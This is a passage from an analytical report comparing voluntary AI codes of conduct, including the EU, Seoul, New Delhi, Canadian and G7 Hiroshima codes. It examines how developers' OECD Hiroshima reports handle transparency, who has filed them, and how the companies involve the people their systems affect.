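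*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, because Bertuzzi also expects signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and a company that wants to sell in Europe may feel it has little choice. But Meta refused to sign. The pressure comes mostly from the Act, which applies to companies, including Meta, whether or not they sign.

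The three codes' lists of signatories overlap only partly. Of the first 16 companies to sign in Seoul, eight have signed the EU code in full, xAI has signed part of it, and seven have not signed it (G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai). At least six companies have signed in Seoul, Brussels and New Delhi: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta signed in Seoul and New Delhi, where no regulator would enforce its commitments, but declined to sign the EU code, which a regulator might have enforced.

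### Canada's national code

Canada's minister of innovation launched a voluntary code on 27 September 2023, and it took effect immediately, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023). The code covers developers of generative AI and "managers", the organisations that run such systems. Its measures fall under six outcomes, including transparency.

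Three of the transparency measures are more direct than their counterparts in the G7's Hiroshima Code. Developers publish a description of the types of data they trained a system on, which the G7 lists as only one option among several, though a one-line description would still tell the novelist very little. Developers also provide a free way to detect content that the system generated. Managers make sure that any system people might mistake for a human is clearly recognisable as AI, whereas the G7 only encourages such notices.

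The code's inclusion duties are more limited. Managers should watch for harm after release, partly through feedback channels for third parties. A rental applicant could in principle report a problem to whoever operates the system, which is the second degree on the scale, but the code does not promise her a reply.

More than 55 organisations had signed Canada's voluntary AI code by mid-2025, according to *Canadian Organizations Sign On to Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post that was later updated. Canada meant the code to serve until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill died when Parliament closed ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains. A new law would have to start from the beginning, so the code is left to substitute for legislation, though it is too loose to do that alone.

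### The codes side by side

The table compares the codes on both duties. It leaves out the *Trento AI Declaration*, whose reference to transparency is too general to compare.

| Code | What developers disclose | Main limit on disclosure | How outsiders take part | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 | Abilities, limits and types of training data, to the public | Little detail required | Feedback channels after release | No regular reporting |
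| Hiroshima, 2023 | A report on each significant release, to the public | Contents are examples; intellectual property | Unspecified consultation; joint beneficial projects | OECD questionnaire |
| Seoul, 2024 | How the company manages severe risks, to the public | Added risk; disproportionate commercial harm | Company explains their role, "if at all" | Safety frameworks due by February 2025 |
| EU, 2025 | Documentation, safety reports and incidents, mainly to the AI Office | Public gets summaries, and only for some models | Consultation is optional; complaints from copyright holders | AI Office, under the AI Act |
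| New Delhi, 2026 | Statistics on usage, to the public or through international projects | User privacy; company picks the categories | Local partners help write language tests | Deadline of the Geneva summit; OECD questionnaire |

The codes reinforce one another in places. A developer that has written a safety report for the AI Office already has much of the material for a public report under Action 3. The G7 calls on developers to consult stakeholders in the Hiroshima Code's preamble, and signatories to the Seoul commitments have to explain whether they do so under Clause VIII. Companies that signed in Seoul and also endorse the Hiroshima Code have no good reason to leave stakeholder consultation out of their reports.

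A company could follow all five codes, because no clause in one forbids what another requires, but the codes differ in what they expect developers to tell the public. Suppose a developer that was in the first group to sign the Seoul commitments, and later signed the EU code and the New Delhi commitment, discovers that its model gives worse advice about medicines in Tamil than in English. The New Delhi commitment may be the reason it ran the test, but does not require it to publish the result. The fault is probably not severe enough to fall under its Seoul safety framework. Under the EU code, the finding might reach only the AI Office or a downstream firm that asked. Only Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code, and perhaps the Canadian measure on limitations, point towards telling the public. Action 3 mentions discrimination and limits on performance, but only as examples.

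## How do developers report against the Hiroshima Code, and who has done so?

Organisations report on the Hiroshima Code by answering an OECD questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name. By 30 November 2026, 44 organisations had filed 60 reports. These organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

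### From pilot to launch

A task force of 17 organisations helped to shape the questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists its members. Most were companies that could expect to answer the questions later, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, also took part. No member represented consumers, workers or tenants, though the Code contains little about these groups that the drafters could have asked about.

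The OECD tested a draft reporting scheme with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The organisations included developers, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that specialise in auditing AI. None came from France, or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year. After the pilot, the OECD planned to build an online form, create a brand for participating organisations, and compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication.

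The OECD launched version 1.0 of the reporting framework on 7 February 2025 and set a first deadline of 15 April. Thirteen companies had promised to file, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The first batch of published reports came from 19 organisations, which OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* describes as diverse.

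### Who may file

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an organisation can report on the Hiroshima Code only if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD), or in a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot report, including Zhipu.ai, which could sign the Seoul commitments.

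A government's membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group does not make companies in its country eligible to report. A company in Cambodia, whose government joined the group in 2024, may therefore be unable to file a report.

The Code focuses on the most advanced AI systems, but the rule on which systems qualify an organisation to report is much looser. Bogen and colleagues explain that the OECD accepts organisations that develop or deploy advanced systems, which it defines as machines that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers almost anything people call AI, which is why a Korean school and the Paris transport operator were able to file reports, as OpenAI did.

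### What the OECD checks

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation has to answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, or for an extra report between the yearly ones.

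An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire can appear under the "HAIP Brand" on an OECD web page, which displays its name, logo and report. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code, but a customer who sees the logo there could easily take it for an endorsement.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

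1. It turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
2. It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
3. It does not respond in time to a request for an extra report.
4. It acted in a way that conflicts with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The only penalty for a misleading report is removal under the fourth ground, which is mild because the company loses only its place on a web page. It is also hard to see how the OECD would apply this ground. Its staff do not check the answers, so they would have to learn of the problem from a journalist, a researcher or an employee. The rules do not specify how such a person should complain or who would decide whether the complaint was right.

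A better reason for companies to be careful is that critics can quote a false answer back at them, as with any public promise. This gives lawyers an incentive to keep the answers accurate but also vague.

The yearly deadline seems flexible. Under the pilot rules, organisations "must" report at least every 12 months, but the OECD (2026) says in its press release for version 2.0 that they "are invited to" update their reports annually.

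### How the questions on transparency changed

Version 1.0 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Only one offers a yes-or-no choice, and companies answered the rest at whatever length they liked.

Version 2.0 of the reporting form came out on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) wanted to make reporting simpler, especially for small and medium-sized firms. The new form has 31 numbered questions, most with tick-boxes, but it has so many follow-up questions that it is not obviously shorter. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. This was a sensible addition because 26 of the 31 organisations in the first batch of new reports build or use agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*.

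The biggest improvement for the public is the attention to plain language. In version 1.0, the OECD asked only whether reports were "clear and understandable". In version 2.0, it asks whether people without technical training can understand them, and includes a box for plain-language summaries. A rental applicant, or a tenants' association acting for her, has a better chance of using a two-page summary than a system card.

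The OECD asks in a single question whether an organisation publishes reports on its systems' abilities and limits and whether these are clear to non-technical readers. The only possible answers are yes, no and not applicable, so a company whose reports are clear only to engineers can't answer accurately. It will probably answer yes, and readers will then learn only that it publishes reports.

The OECD's questions about the content of reports became less specific in version 2.0. In version 1.0, the OECD listed the kinds of content in Action 3, including assessments of harmful bias, discrimination, privacy and fairness, and asked which of them a company publishes. In version 2.0, one box covers a summary of all evaluations of "safety, security, and societal risks", with human rights, privacy and "differential outcomes across user groups" included only as examples. A company that publishes its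 security tests but nothing on bias could reasonably tick that box.

A tick also shows little about how often a company publishes such information, because the OECD asks what is available for "any of your AI products". A developer that published a bias test for one model in 2024 and none for its next five could still tick the box, although Action 3 calls for a report on every significant release. In version 1.0, the OECD asked how companies cover new significant releases. It now asks how often they update their reports, with "at or before major product releases" as one possible answer.

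Some of this matters less because the OECD asks companies to link to the published information, so readers can check whether the bias test exists. In version 1.0, a company could write several paragraphs about its commitment to fairness without citing any evidence.

On training data, version 1.0 had an open-ended question about whether a company provides information on its sources. The new form has boxes for ways of doing so, including public documents, confidential sharing and reports to regulators, and requests links to anything public. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her books could at least see whether the company tells the public about its sources or only a regulator.

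The new question on usage data follows the New Delhi commitments. Companies that answer yes either link to the statistics they publish or describe them.

### How the questions on inclusion changed

In version 1.0, the OECD asked three main questions on inclusion: whether a "diverse set of stakeholders" could report faults, how the company worked with "relevant stakeholders" to reduce risks, and whether it worked with civil society and community groups on global problems. These questions follow the Code's wording closely, so they share its main gap. A company could answer all three fully without mentioning anyone its systems might harm.

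In version 2.0, the OECD added several boxes that relate more directly to affected people. A company can report that it consults outsiders, such as civil society groups, when deciding what counts as a risk, that it looks specifically for risks to vulnerable groups, or that it assesses effects on fundamental rights. None of these boxes requires the company to have spoken to the people concerned, but the form now at least prompts companies to think about them.

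The OECD also replaced two of the open questions with tables. In one, a company marks which groups can use its channels for reporting risks and incidents. In the other, it marks which groups it works with to reduce risks that could spread through society. It marks each group "always" or "as relevant". The groups include employees, regulators, business customers, academics and civil society organisations. Both tables also have a row near the bottom labelled "Media / general public (people or communities indirectly impacted)".

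This is the first time either version mentions people affected by AI as a group that might take part in managing risk. But the row is badly designed, because a company with a busy press office and no contact with any affected community can truthfully tick it. Readers can't tell which of the two the company means unless it explains in the text box that follows. The word "indirectly" is also odd, since a rejected rental applicant is affected directly.

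The new checkbox on languages covers "multilingual and cross-cultural evaluation" and reuses the New Delhi wording on local ecosystems. The OECD's examples of these ecosystems are national AI institutes and groups that specialise in testing a language, so neither ticking the box nor making the commitment means that a developer consulted any speakers.

The question about community groups is weaker in version 2.0. In version 1.0, the OECD asked directly whether a company works with civil society and community groups. It now asks whether a company pursues projects of public benefit, "including through partnerships with civil society and community groups". A company that builds a flood-warning system alone can therefore answer yes. Companies can describe partnerships in a follow-up, but those without any no longer have to answer "no".

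Copyright holders are again treated better than other people with complaints. The new form has a box for a contact point where creators can complain about outputs that infringe their rights. Neither version asks whether an affected person can appeal against a result or expect a reply. A company can tick a box to say it uses the OECD's due diligence guidance, which recommends appeals and consultation, but it does not have to specify which parts it follows.

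| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 39 questions, nearly all open | 31 numbered questions, mostly tick-boxes with text |
| Bias, discrimination and fairness | Named in the list of published content | Inside one box for all safety and societal evaluations |
| Plain language | "Clear and understandable" reports | Clarity for non-technical readers; box for summaries |
| Training data | Open question on sources | Boxes for public and confidential sharing, plus links |
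| Usage data | No question | Yes or no, plus links |
| Who can report faults | Open question on "diverse" stakeholders | Table of groups; affected people share a row with the media |
| Who helps to reduce risks | Open question on "relevant" stakeholders | A similar table, with the same shared row |
| Testing in neglected languages | No question | One box |
| Work with community groups | A question of its own | Part of a question on public-benefit projects |
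| Appeals and remedies | No question | No question |

### Who has filed

As of 30 November 2026, the OECD listed 25 reports from the first round and 35 from the second. Of the second-round reports, 31 were dated 2 October. Sixteen organisations filed in both rounds, and 19 joined in the second.

Japan led the first round with nine reports, followed by the United States with seven. France had none in the first round but led the second with ten, probably helped by the fact that the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during the French G7 presidency. No organisation based in Italy or the United Kingdom has filed in either round, although both countries belong to the G7. (Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but Google files as an American company.)

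Most of the newcomers do not build large models. They include Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Such firms are useful additions because they often deploy AI systems, which puts them closer than model developers to the people affected. But the rising total shows little about whether the companies behind the most powerful systems are becoming more open. The table covers the best-known developers.

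| Developer | First round | Second round, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Anthropic | Filed | Filed |
| Microsoft | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Apparently filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged, not listed |
| AI21 (Israel) | Filed | Not listed |
| Cohere (Canada) | Did not file | Filed |
| Mistral AI (France) | Did not file | Pledged, not listed |
| Meta | Did not file | Not listed |
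| xAI | Did not file | Not listed |
| Developers based in China | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The OECD published Google's first report on 18 April 2025. An American report of 2 October 2026 is very probably Google's second.

The six large developers that signed in Seoul, Brussels and New Delhi have all filed at least one Hiroshima report, but none of the other ten original Seoul signatories has. Those ten include Naver and Samsung, which could file from South Korea. Hiroshima reports therefore add detail only about companies that were already fairly willing to make public promises.

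Meta's absence is the most surprising, because it was on the task force. At most eight of the task force's 17 members filed in the first round, counting Amazon's report for its cloud division and Google's for DeepMind. Some of the others, such as the French testing laboratory LNE, had little to report as developers, but that doesn't explain the absence of Meta, Mistral AI or Databricks, an American data and AI company. OpenText, a Canadian software firm also on the task force, filed in the second round.

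### Pledges and late reports

In the first round, all 13 companies that had promised a report at the launch published one. Twelve did so in April 2025, and Amazon followed on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline.

The second round has gone less well so far. More than 50 organisations had pledged by the end of May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list six months later. Those missing include Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT filed reports although they were not listed among the pledgers.

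The organisations that pledged to report but have not done so can still keep their pledge, because it had no firm date and the OECD accepts reports at any time. The OECD first encouraged organisations to file by 1 September to be part of its next review, but in *Inside AI risk management* its staff now promise to include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Many of the organisations yet to report are small French firms, for which even a simplified form is a lot of work. A lack of staff does not excuse Amazon, whose first report ran to 23 pages by the count of Bogen and colleagues.

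Nine organisations from the first round had not filed again by 30 November, so their latest reports were all more than a year old. The nine include Amazon, SoftBank, AI21 and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Under the pilot rules, the OECD could remove any of them from the brand page. TELUS Digital, also one of the nine, has a fair defence because it belongs to the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, which did file again.

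Out-of-date reports are a particular problem in AI because the technology changes quickly. A customer reading AI21's March 2025 report would learn what the company did before most of today's AI agents existed.

### Why companies file

Ema and two colleagues at Japanese universities asked the first 19 organizations to file reports for interviews about why they had taken part. Eleven agreed, seven of them Japanese and four American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviews, held in April and May 2025, lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. In most cases the researchers spoke to the people who had drafted their company's report, who gave their own views anonymously.

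Ema and colleagues found that companies wrote for five different audiences:

- International bodies, such as the OECD and the G7, from which companies hoped for recognition and a voice in setting global norms.
- Governments and regulators, whom they wanted to reassure and, in some cases, influence.
- Business customers and technical partners, who need to know how a supplier tests its systems before signing a contract.
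- The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.
- Their own employees.

Many interviewees highly valued the internal benefits of reporting. To answer the questions, a company's legal, security and research departments had to agree on what the company actually does, and this sometimes improved its internal arrangements. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* likewise describes several internal benefits that participants reported. The claim that coordination improved is believable, since few people would make up such an ordinary benefit to impress an interviewer. Several Japanese companies also complained about how hard that coordination was.

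Salesforce, an American business software company, has given commercial reasons for reporting. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the company's view that a common questionnaire makes AI rules less fragmented and that openness can help a firm compete. A supplier that can send every customer the same public report does not have to answer dozens of private questionnaires.

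The five audiences do not include people affected by AI systems. The closest is the general public, but the study's examples of that group are people whose good opinion a company wants, such as investors and future staff. Nobody in the study described writing for someone like a rejected rental applicant. This fits with several interviewees' complaint that the framework is little known even inside their own companies.

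The choice of audience also affects what companies write. Interviewees were unsure how much detail to give and whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies. Reports ranged from about 10 to 60 pages. The researchers suggested that each company state its intended audience at the start, which would be easy and would spare readers some frustration. They also proposed a more structured questionnaire, and the OECD produced one the following year.

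The study's researchers interviewed only companies that had filed, so their findings cannot explain why Meta did not file. They asked Anthropic and seven other filers for interviews without success. The companies they interviewed also had some reason to describe their motives favourably, even with a promise of anonymity.

### Should anyone rank the reports?

The most heated disagreement in the study was about ranking the reports. On 3 June 2025 the researchers met most of the interviewees in Tokyo, along with Japanese officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking.

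One objection was that rankings would drive companies away. Filing is voluntary, so a low-ranked company could stop filing, while a company that never filed would face no embarrassment. Another was that companies would write their reports to score well. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it their target. They also argue that a single scale ignores differences between industries and cultures.

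The researchers now largely agree with the objectors. They describe a report as a form of "credit for transparency efforts" and suggest leaving external audits to other schemes. They also warn audit firms, rating agencies and the press against superficial scores. They add in a shorter account, the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, that several participants wanted even a modest report to earn praise rather than a penalty.

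Companies that publish reports have an interest in not being graded. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker, so readers cannot tell whether the objections came from companies, officials or both. The researchers do not list customers or campaigners, who might want a ranking, among the groups present.

There is also a good case for ranking the reports. The OECD says it wants to make companies' safeguards easier to compare, and few people will read 60 reports to compare them on their own. The researchers hope investors will come to value the reports, but investors can reward good reports only if someone helps them identify which ones are good. If every filer gets the same credit, a company that spends months on a frank account of its failures gains no more than one that fills 10 pages with generalities.

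The fear that rankings will drive companies away from reporting is reasonable, but it applies mainly to rankings that leave out companies that haven't filed. A ranking could include non-filers such as Meta and xAI and give them no marks for reporting, so even a weak report would score higher than none. Anyone could publish such a ranking without the OECD's permission, because the reports are public.

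Whether Goodhart's law is a serious problem depends on how reports are scored. Counting ticks in version 2.0 would be a bad method, because ticking a box takes no effort and the OECD does not verify the ticks. It would be better to follow the links and score what they contain, much as CRFM at Stanford scores companies on narrow indicators. Even if a developer published a bias test only to improve its score, the test would be public.

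Comparing companies on one question at a time would avoid most of the objections to a single league table. A hospital could compare how suppliers test for errors, and a security researcher could compare their reward schemes. A tenants' association would find it harder to learn which developers let affected people report a problem at any time, because the OECD's form puts those people in the same row as journalists.

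## What do the reports say about openness and about affected people?

In their Hiroshima reports, companies write at length about testing and publishing but very little about the people their systems affect. When they mention outsiders, they usually mean security researchers, academics, governments, or charities that use their products. Some developers have asked a thousand or more ordinary people how AI should behave, but they hardly mention this in the reports.

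### Three companies, four questions

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed their reports on 15 April 2025 and answered the same version 1.0 questions. The four questions most directly related to openness and inclusion cover what a company publishes about its systems, how it shares the results of risk evaluations with "a diverse set of stakeholders", what it discloses about training data, and whether it works with civil society and community groups.

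| Question | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | A card or addendum with each model release | Model cards, 40 notes on platform services, FAQs for applications | System cards for releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks |
| Sharing evaluation results | Refers to its website | Mainly through published documents | Some published; some shared with companies and authorities |
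| Training data | Refers to its website | "High level" information | General information, limited by trade secrets |
| Civil society and community groups | Refers to its website | Three joint projects | Non-profits that build on its models, with funding for eight |

Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code calls for a report on every "significant" release without defining the word, and the companies interpret it differently. Anthropic publishes something with every model. Microsoft provides a model card when it releases or significantly updates a model that it trained. OpenAI "typically" publishes a card when a release advances the frontier of AI abilities or brings a new kind of risk. Under OpenAI's rule, a cheaper version of an existing model might not need a card, even if millions of people switched to it. Anthropic's rule is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company doesn't have to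 judge which models are significant.

Anthropic also makes the boldest claim. Asked which kinds of content in Action 3 it publishes, it replied that "all of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation". It mentioned a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not say where to find each item. Page references would have made the claim much easier to verify.

Microsoft does more for readers without technical training. It has published 40 Transparency Notes since 2019, each of which follows the same template and covers a service's abilities, limits and intended uses. It also requires applications such as its Copilot assistant to have an FAQ page, because their users are less likely to be developers or to look for documentation.

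None of the three companies names a civil society group that received evaluation results in its answer to the question about them. Microsoft calls its published documents the "primary way" it shares such information. OpenAI publishes some of what it learns from detecting malicious use and shares other findings with companies, industry groups and authorities. Microsoft's answer is fair because published documents are available to everyone, though a group such as a tenants' association is unlikely to come across a technical report.

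OpenAI discloses little about its training data, but it does give a reason, "trade secret sensitivities". A novelist would learn more from its answer to a separate question about copyright, where OpenAI says it filters out websites it has identified as hosting pirated content and sites whose owners have opted out of training. An opt-out by her publisher helps her if the text of her books appears only on the publisher's site, but it doesn't cover copies on other people's sites. She still can't find out whether OpenAI used her work.

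The same question covers "data annotation and enrichment", such as labelling examples or rating a model's answers. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft addresses this work in its answer. These workers are among the people AI development affects most directly, and some spend their days reading disturbing material.

OpenAI gives the fullest answer on community groups. Its partners include Digital Green, which is bringing an AI adviser for farmers to 12 Indian states, and Kytabu, which was testing a learning app in 10 Kenyan schools. Through a separate programme, OpenAI gives eight non-profits advice, money and credit for its models. Microsoft describes three projects, including one with Catholic Relief Services to predict food shortages in Malawi.

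These projects fit Action 9, which asks developers to work with such groups on global problems. OpenAI's partners seem to have had real influence, since they designed many of the tools. But they are helping to apply AI, and neither company describes a community group examining a model for possible harm. A farmer who loses a crop after bad advice from an AI tool is in a very different position from the organisation that chose to build the tool.

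### Answers that send the reader elsewhere

Anthropic's report is short because 36 of its 39 answers refer readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. The other three are a "yes" to using incident reports, a description of staff training, and an explanation of how users learn that Claude is an AI. The answer on community groups is a single sentence directing readers to a section called "Public Benefit Research and Support".

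On the Hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic describes how it monitors its models after release and how outsiders can report problems. It has a public disclosure policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, and it runs private bug bounty programmes. The page also lists the codes these practices relate to, including the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments, which helps readers see what the company does about several codes at once.

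Web pages change, so a reader who follows the links from the April 2025 report may find a description of what Anthropic does now rather than what it did then. In a PDF with much the same text as the web page, Anthropic writes that it regularly updates its "classifiers" (programs that detect misuse), whereas the web page refers more broadly to "detection methods" and lists one more related commitment. These differences are trivial, but Anthropic could make larger edits just as easily.

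Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the companies that filed in the first round relied heavily on links. Their study comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. They distinguish links that add detail from links that replace an answer. Large firms with many public documents tended to use more links, while smaller firms more often answered in the report itself. The researchers see a paradox in this, because the companies with the most staff and under the most scrutiny may give the least detail.

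Bogen and colleagues also accept the main defence of linking, that a well-kept library of documents is an established way to inform outsiders and can serve several reporting schemes at once. Such a library suits a customer who wants to know a supplier's current practice, but it is much less useful to someone comparing 24 companies or checking what one company changed over a year. They therefore recommend that companies answer within the report, even by copying and pasting, and briefly explain each link.

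Microsoft's report is closer to that advice. One drawback is its extreme length, and its first answer repeats a paragraph. Still, a reader can search a long document, and its contents will not change without notice.

### Whom do companies ask about risks?

OpenAI's best evidence of listening to outsiders is in its answer on testing. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 external testers access to early versions over several months. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI says its network of testers offers "diverse perspectives and lived experiences" as well as expertise. For example, a tester who grew up speaking Yoruba might notice an insult that an engineer in California would miss.

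This testing is a more relevant kind of inclusion than a charity project because it concerns the model's risks and happens before release. But OpenAI describes the testers as experts and asks them to find faults. They do not represent anyone, and OpenAI does not describe giving them a say in whether to release the model.

After releasing a product, OpenAI offers a form for users to report unexpected or unwanted behaviour. It says that its channels for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities are also open to "other stakeholders", so a man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal could presumably write in, though OpenAI does not promise a reply in that answer. Microsoft requires its product teams to build ways for users to raise concerns. When someone reports a security flaw, Microsoft also checks the repair with that person "when feasible".

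Microsoft gives the most detailed account of how a company reviews a risky product. Its employees must refer a system for special review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool for screening rental applicants would probably meet the first test. Employees referred 396 cases in 2024, and 77% of these involved generative AI. The reviewers include people with expertise in human rights and social science, but most of them, like the people who refer the cases, are Microsoft employees.

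One of Microsoft's examples is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report on a scan. The reviewers worried most that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. Microsoft had more than 100 radiologists try the tool on 40,000 reports, interviewed radiologists in two rounds and made three site visits. It then changed the model based on what it had learned. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

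Few companies gave figures like these. The figures do not measure accuracy, since a tired radiologist might accept a wrong draft, but they do show that users tested the product thoroughly and influenced it. The account mentions patients only as the people whose records are at stake. It is reasonable to leave them out of some of the testing, because most patients cannot judge whether a summary matches a scan, but they could say whether they want to be told that software wrote the first draft.

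Microsoft also wrote a Transparency Note on the tool's abilities and limits. It gives the note to customers and, on request, to prospective customers, groups that do not include patients.

### What the OECD found

The OECD's working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analyses the first 20 organisations' reports. A shorter OECD account, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. The most important for affected people is that companies often work with academics and governments, but their contact with civil society is "less developed".

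The OECD gives no figures for this in the shorter account, but it fits the three reports above. Academics bring technical skills, and governments can regulate a company or buy its products. A tenants' association brings mostly complaints, and it may have no one with the time to read a draft evaluation. These differences probably help explain why a company under no obligation would consult the university first, though they don't make the association's knowledge less useful.

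The reports also found that openness varies with a company's customers. Firms that sell to the public tend to publish model or system cards, while firms that sell to other businesses share information mainly through contracts. If a landlord's software supplier describes its tool's weaknesses only in a contract, for example, the landlord can read about them but rental applicants can't.

The OECD also found that most organisations tell users when AI is involved, through their policies and the design of their products. Far fewer use watermarks or similar tools to mark the content, and those that do are mostly larger firms running trials. This is unsurprising, because telling people that they are talking to a machine takes little effort and requires no new technology.

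The OECD is too optimistic in concluding that the first round signals a cultural shift in which transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception". Twenty organisations volunteered to describe themselves, and companies that dislike disclosure could stay out, so the reports cannot establish what is normal in the industry.

The second round should give better evidence on civil society, because the tables in the new form have separate rows for academics and civil society organisations. All three companies have filed again on that form. But the form has a single box for sharing evaluation results with "AI safety institutes, civil society or academic partners", which a company can tick if it shares results with only one university. The form has a similar box for information on training data. Readers will have to rely on the written answers to tell these groups apart, at least until the OECD publishes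 its next review, for which it is still collecting reports.

### Vague answers and missing figures

Bogen and colleagues published a more critical study in January 2026. They read 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed civil society representatives, staff at major developers and deployers, and some of the framework's designers. Unlike the Japanese researchers who had interviewed 11 filers, they also sought out organisations that knew about the framework but had not filed.

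Their survey drew 110 responses, with researchers as the largest group. They recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results may not represent the whole field. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. These people were interested enough in AI governance to answer a survey about it, so the wider public has probably not heard of the framework.

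The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as businesses that use AI. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Comparing two reports might therefore mean comparing one company's general policy with another's account of a single product.

Even the more detailed answers were general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. They tended to say that they had policies on privacy but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or stopped a model from revealing them.

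Bogen and colleagues rightly put part of the blame on the questionnaire. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how it does X or whether X works. Companies could still add figures, as Microsoft did for Smart Impression.

The lack of figures matters most to outsiders who want to challenge a company. A tenants' association can do little with a statement that a developer tests for bias. If it knew that a model wrongly flagged 4% of one group's rental applications and 9% of another's, it could take the numbers to the landlord, a journalist or a regulator.

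In version 2.0, the OECD invites more detail, with a space under most questions for "Tools used / Metrics used", but a company can fill it in by naming a metric without giving a score. The follow-up on telling users that they are dealing with AI is the only place where the OECD invites companies to say whether a measure is still planned or in testing. No question covers whether anyone independent has audited the answers, although Bogen and colleagues had recommended more openness about audits.

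The study nonetheless argues that the framework is worth keeping. It found, as the Japanese researchers did, that reporting can help a company put its internal arrangements in order. Some small developers used detailed reports to show customers that they were more mature than their size suggested. Buyers can learn how a supplier handles faults and incidents before they sign a contract, and companies can copy one another's good ideas.

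These benefits are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for the weaknesses. The researchers observed the vagueness directly in the reports, but they mostly describe the benefits as things that reports "can" or "may" bring. They warn that people may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise if nobody knows how companies apply the practices they describe.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. The study discloses both facts. It criticizes large developers most sharply, so the donations do not seem to have softened its criticism much.

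The researchers say less about inclusion. They list seven points that a good answer on risk might cover, such as whether the safety team is independent of the product team, what the board oversees, and whether the company deals with everyday harms as well as extreme ones. None of these points covers whom the company consulted. They also suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when choosing suppliers, which could help affected people indirectly. If a city's housing office bought software only from firms that published bias results, tenants would benefit without reading the reports.

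### Asking the public how AI should behave

Several developers have gone well beyond feedback forms. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Participants used a program called Polis to vote on one another's proposed principles and add their own. Polis groups people by how they vote and identifies statements with support across the groups.

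The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on language and mathematics. The project remained an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

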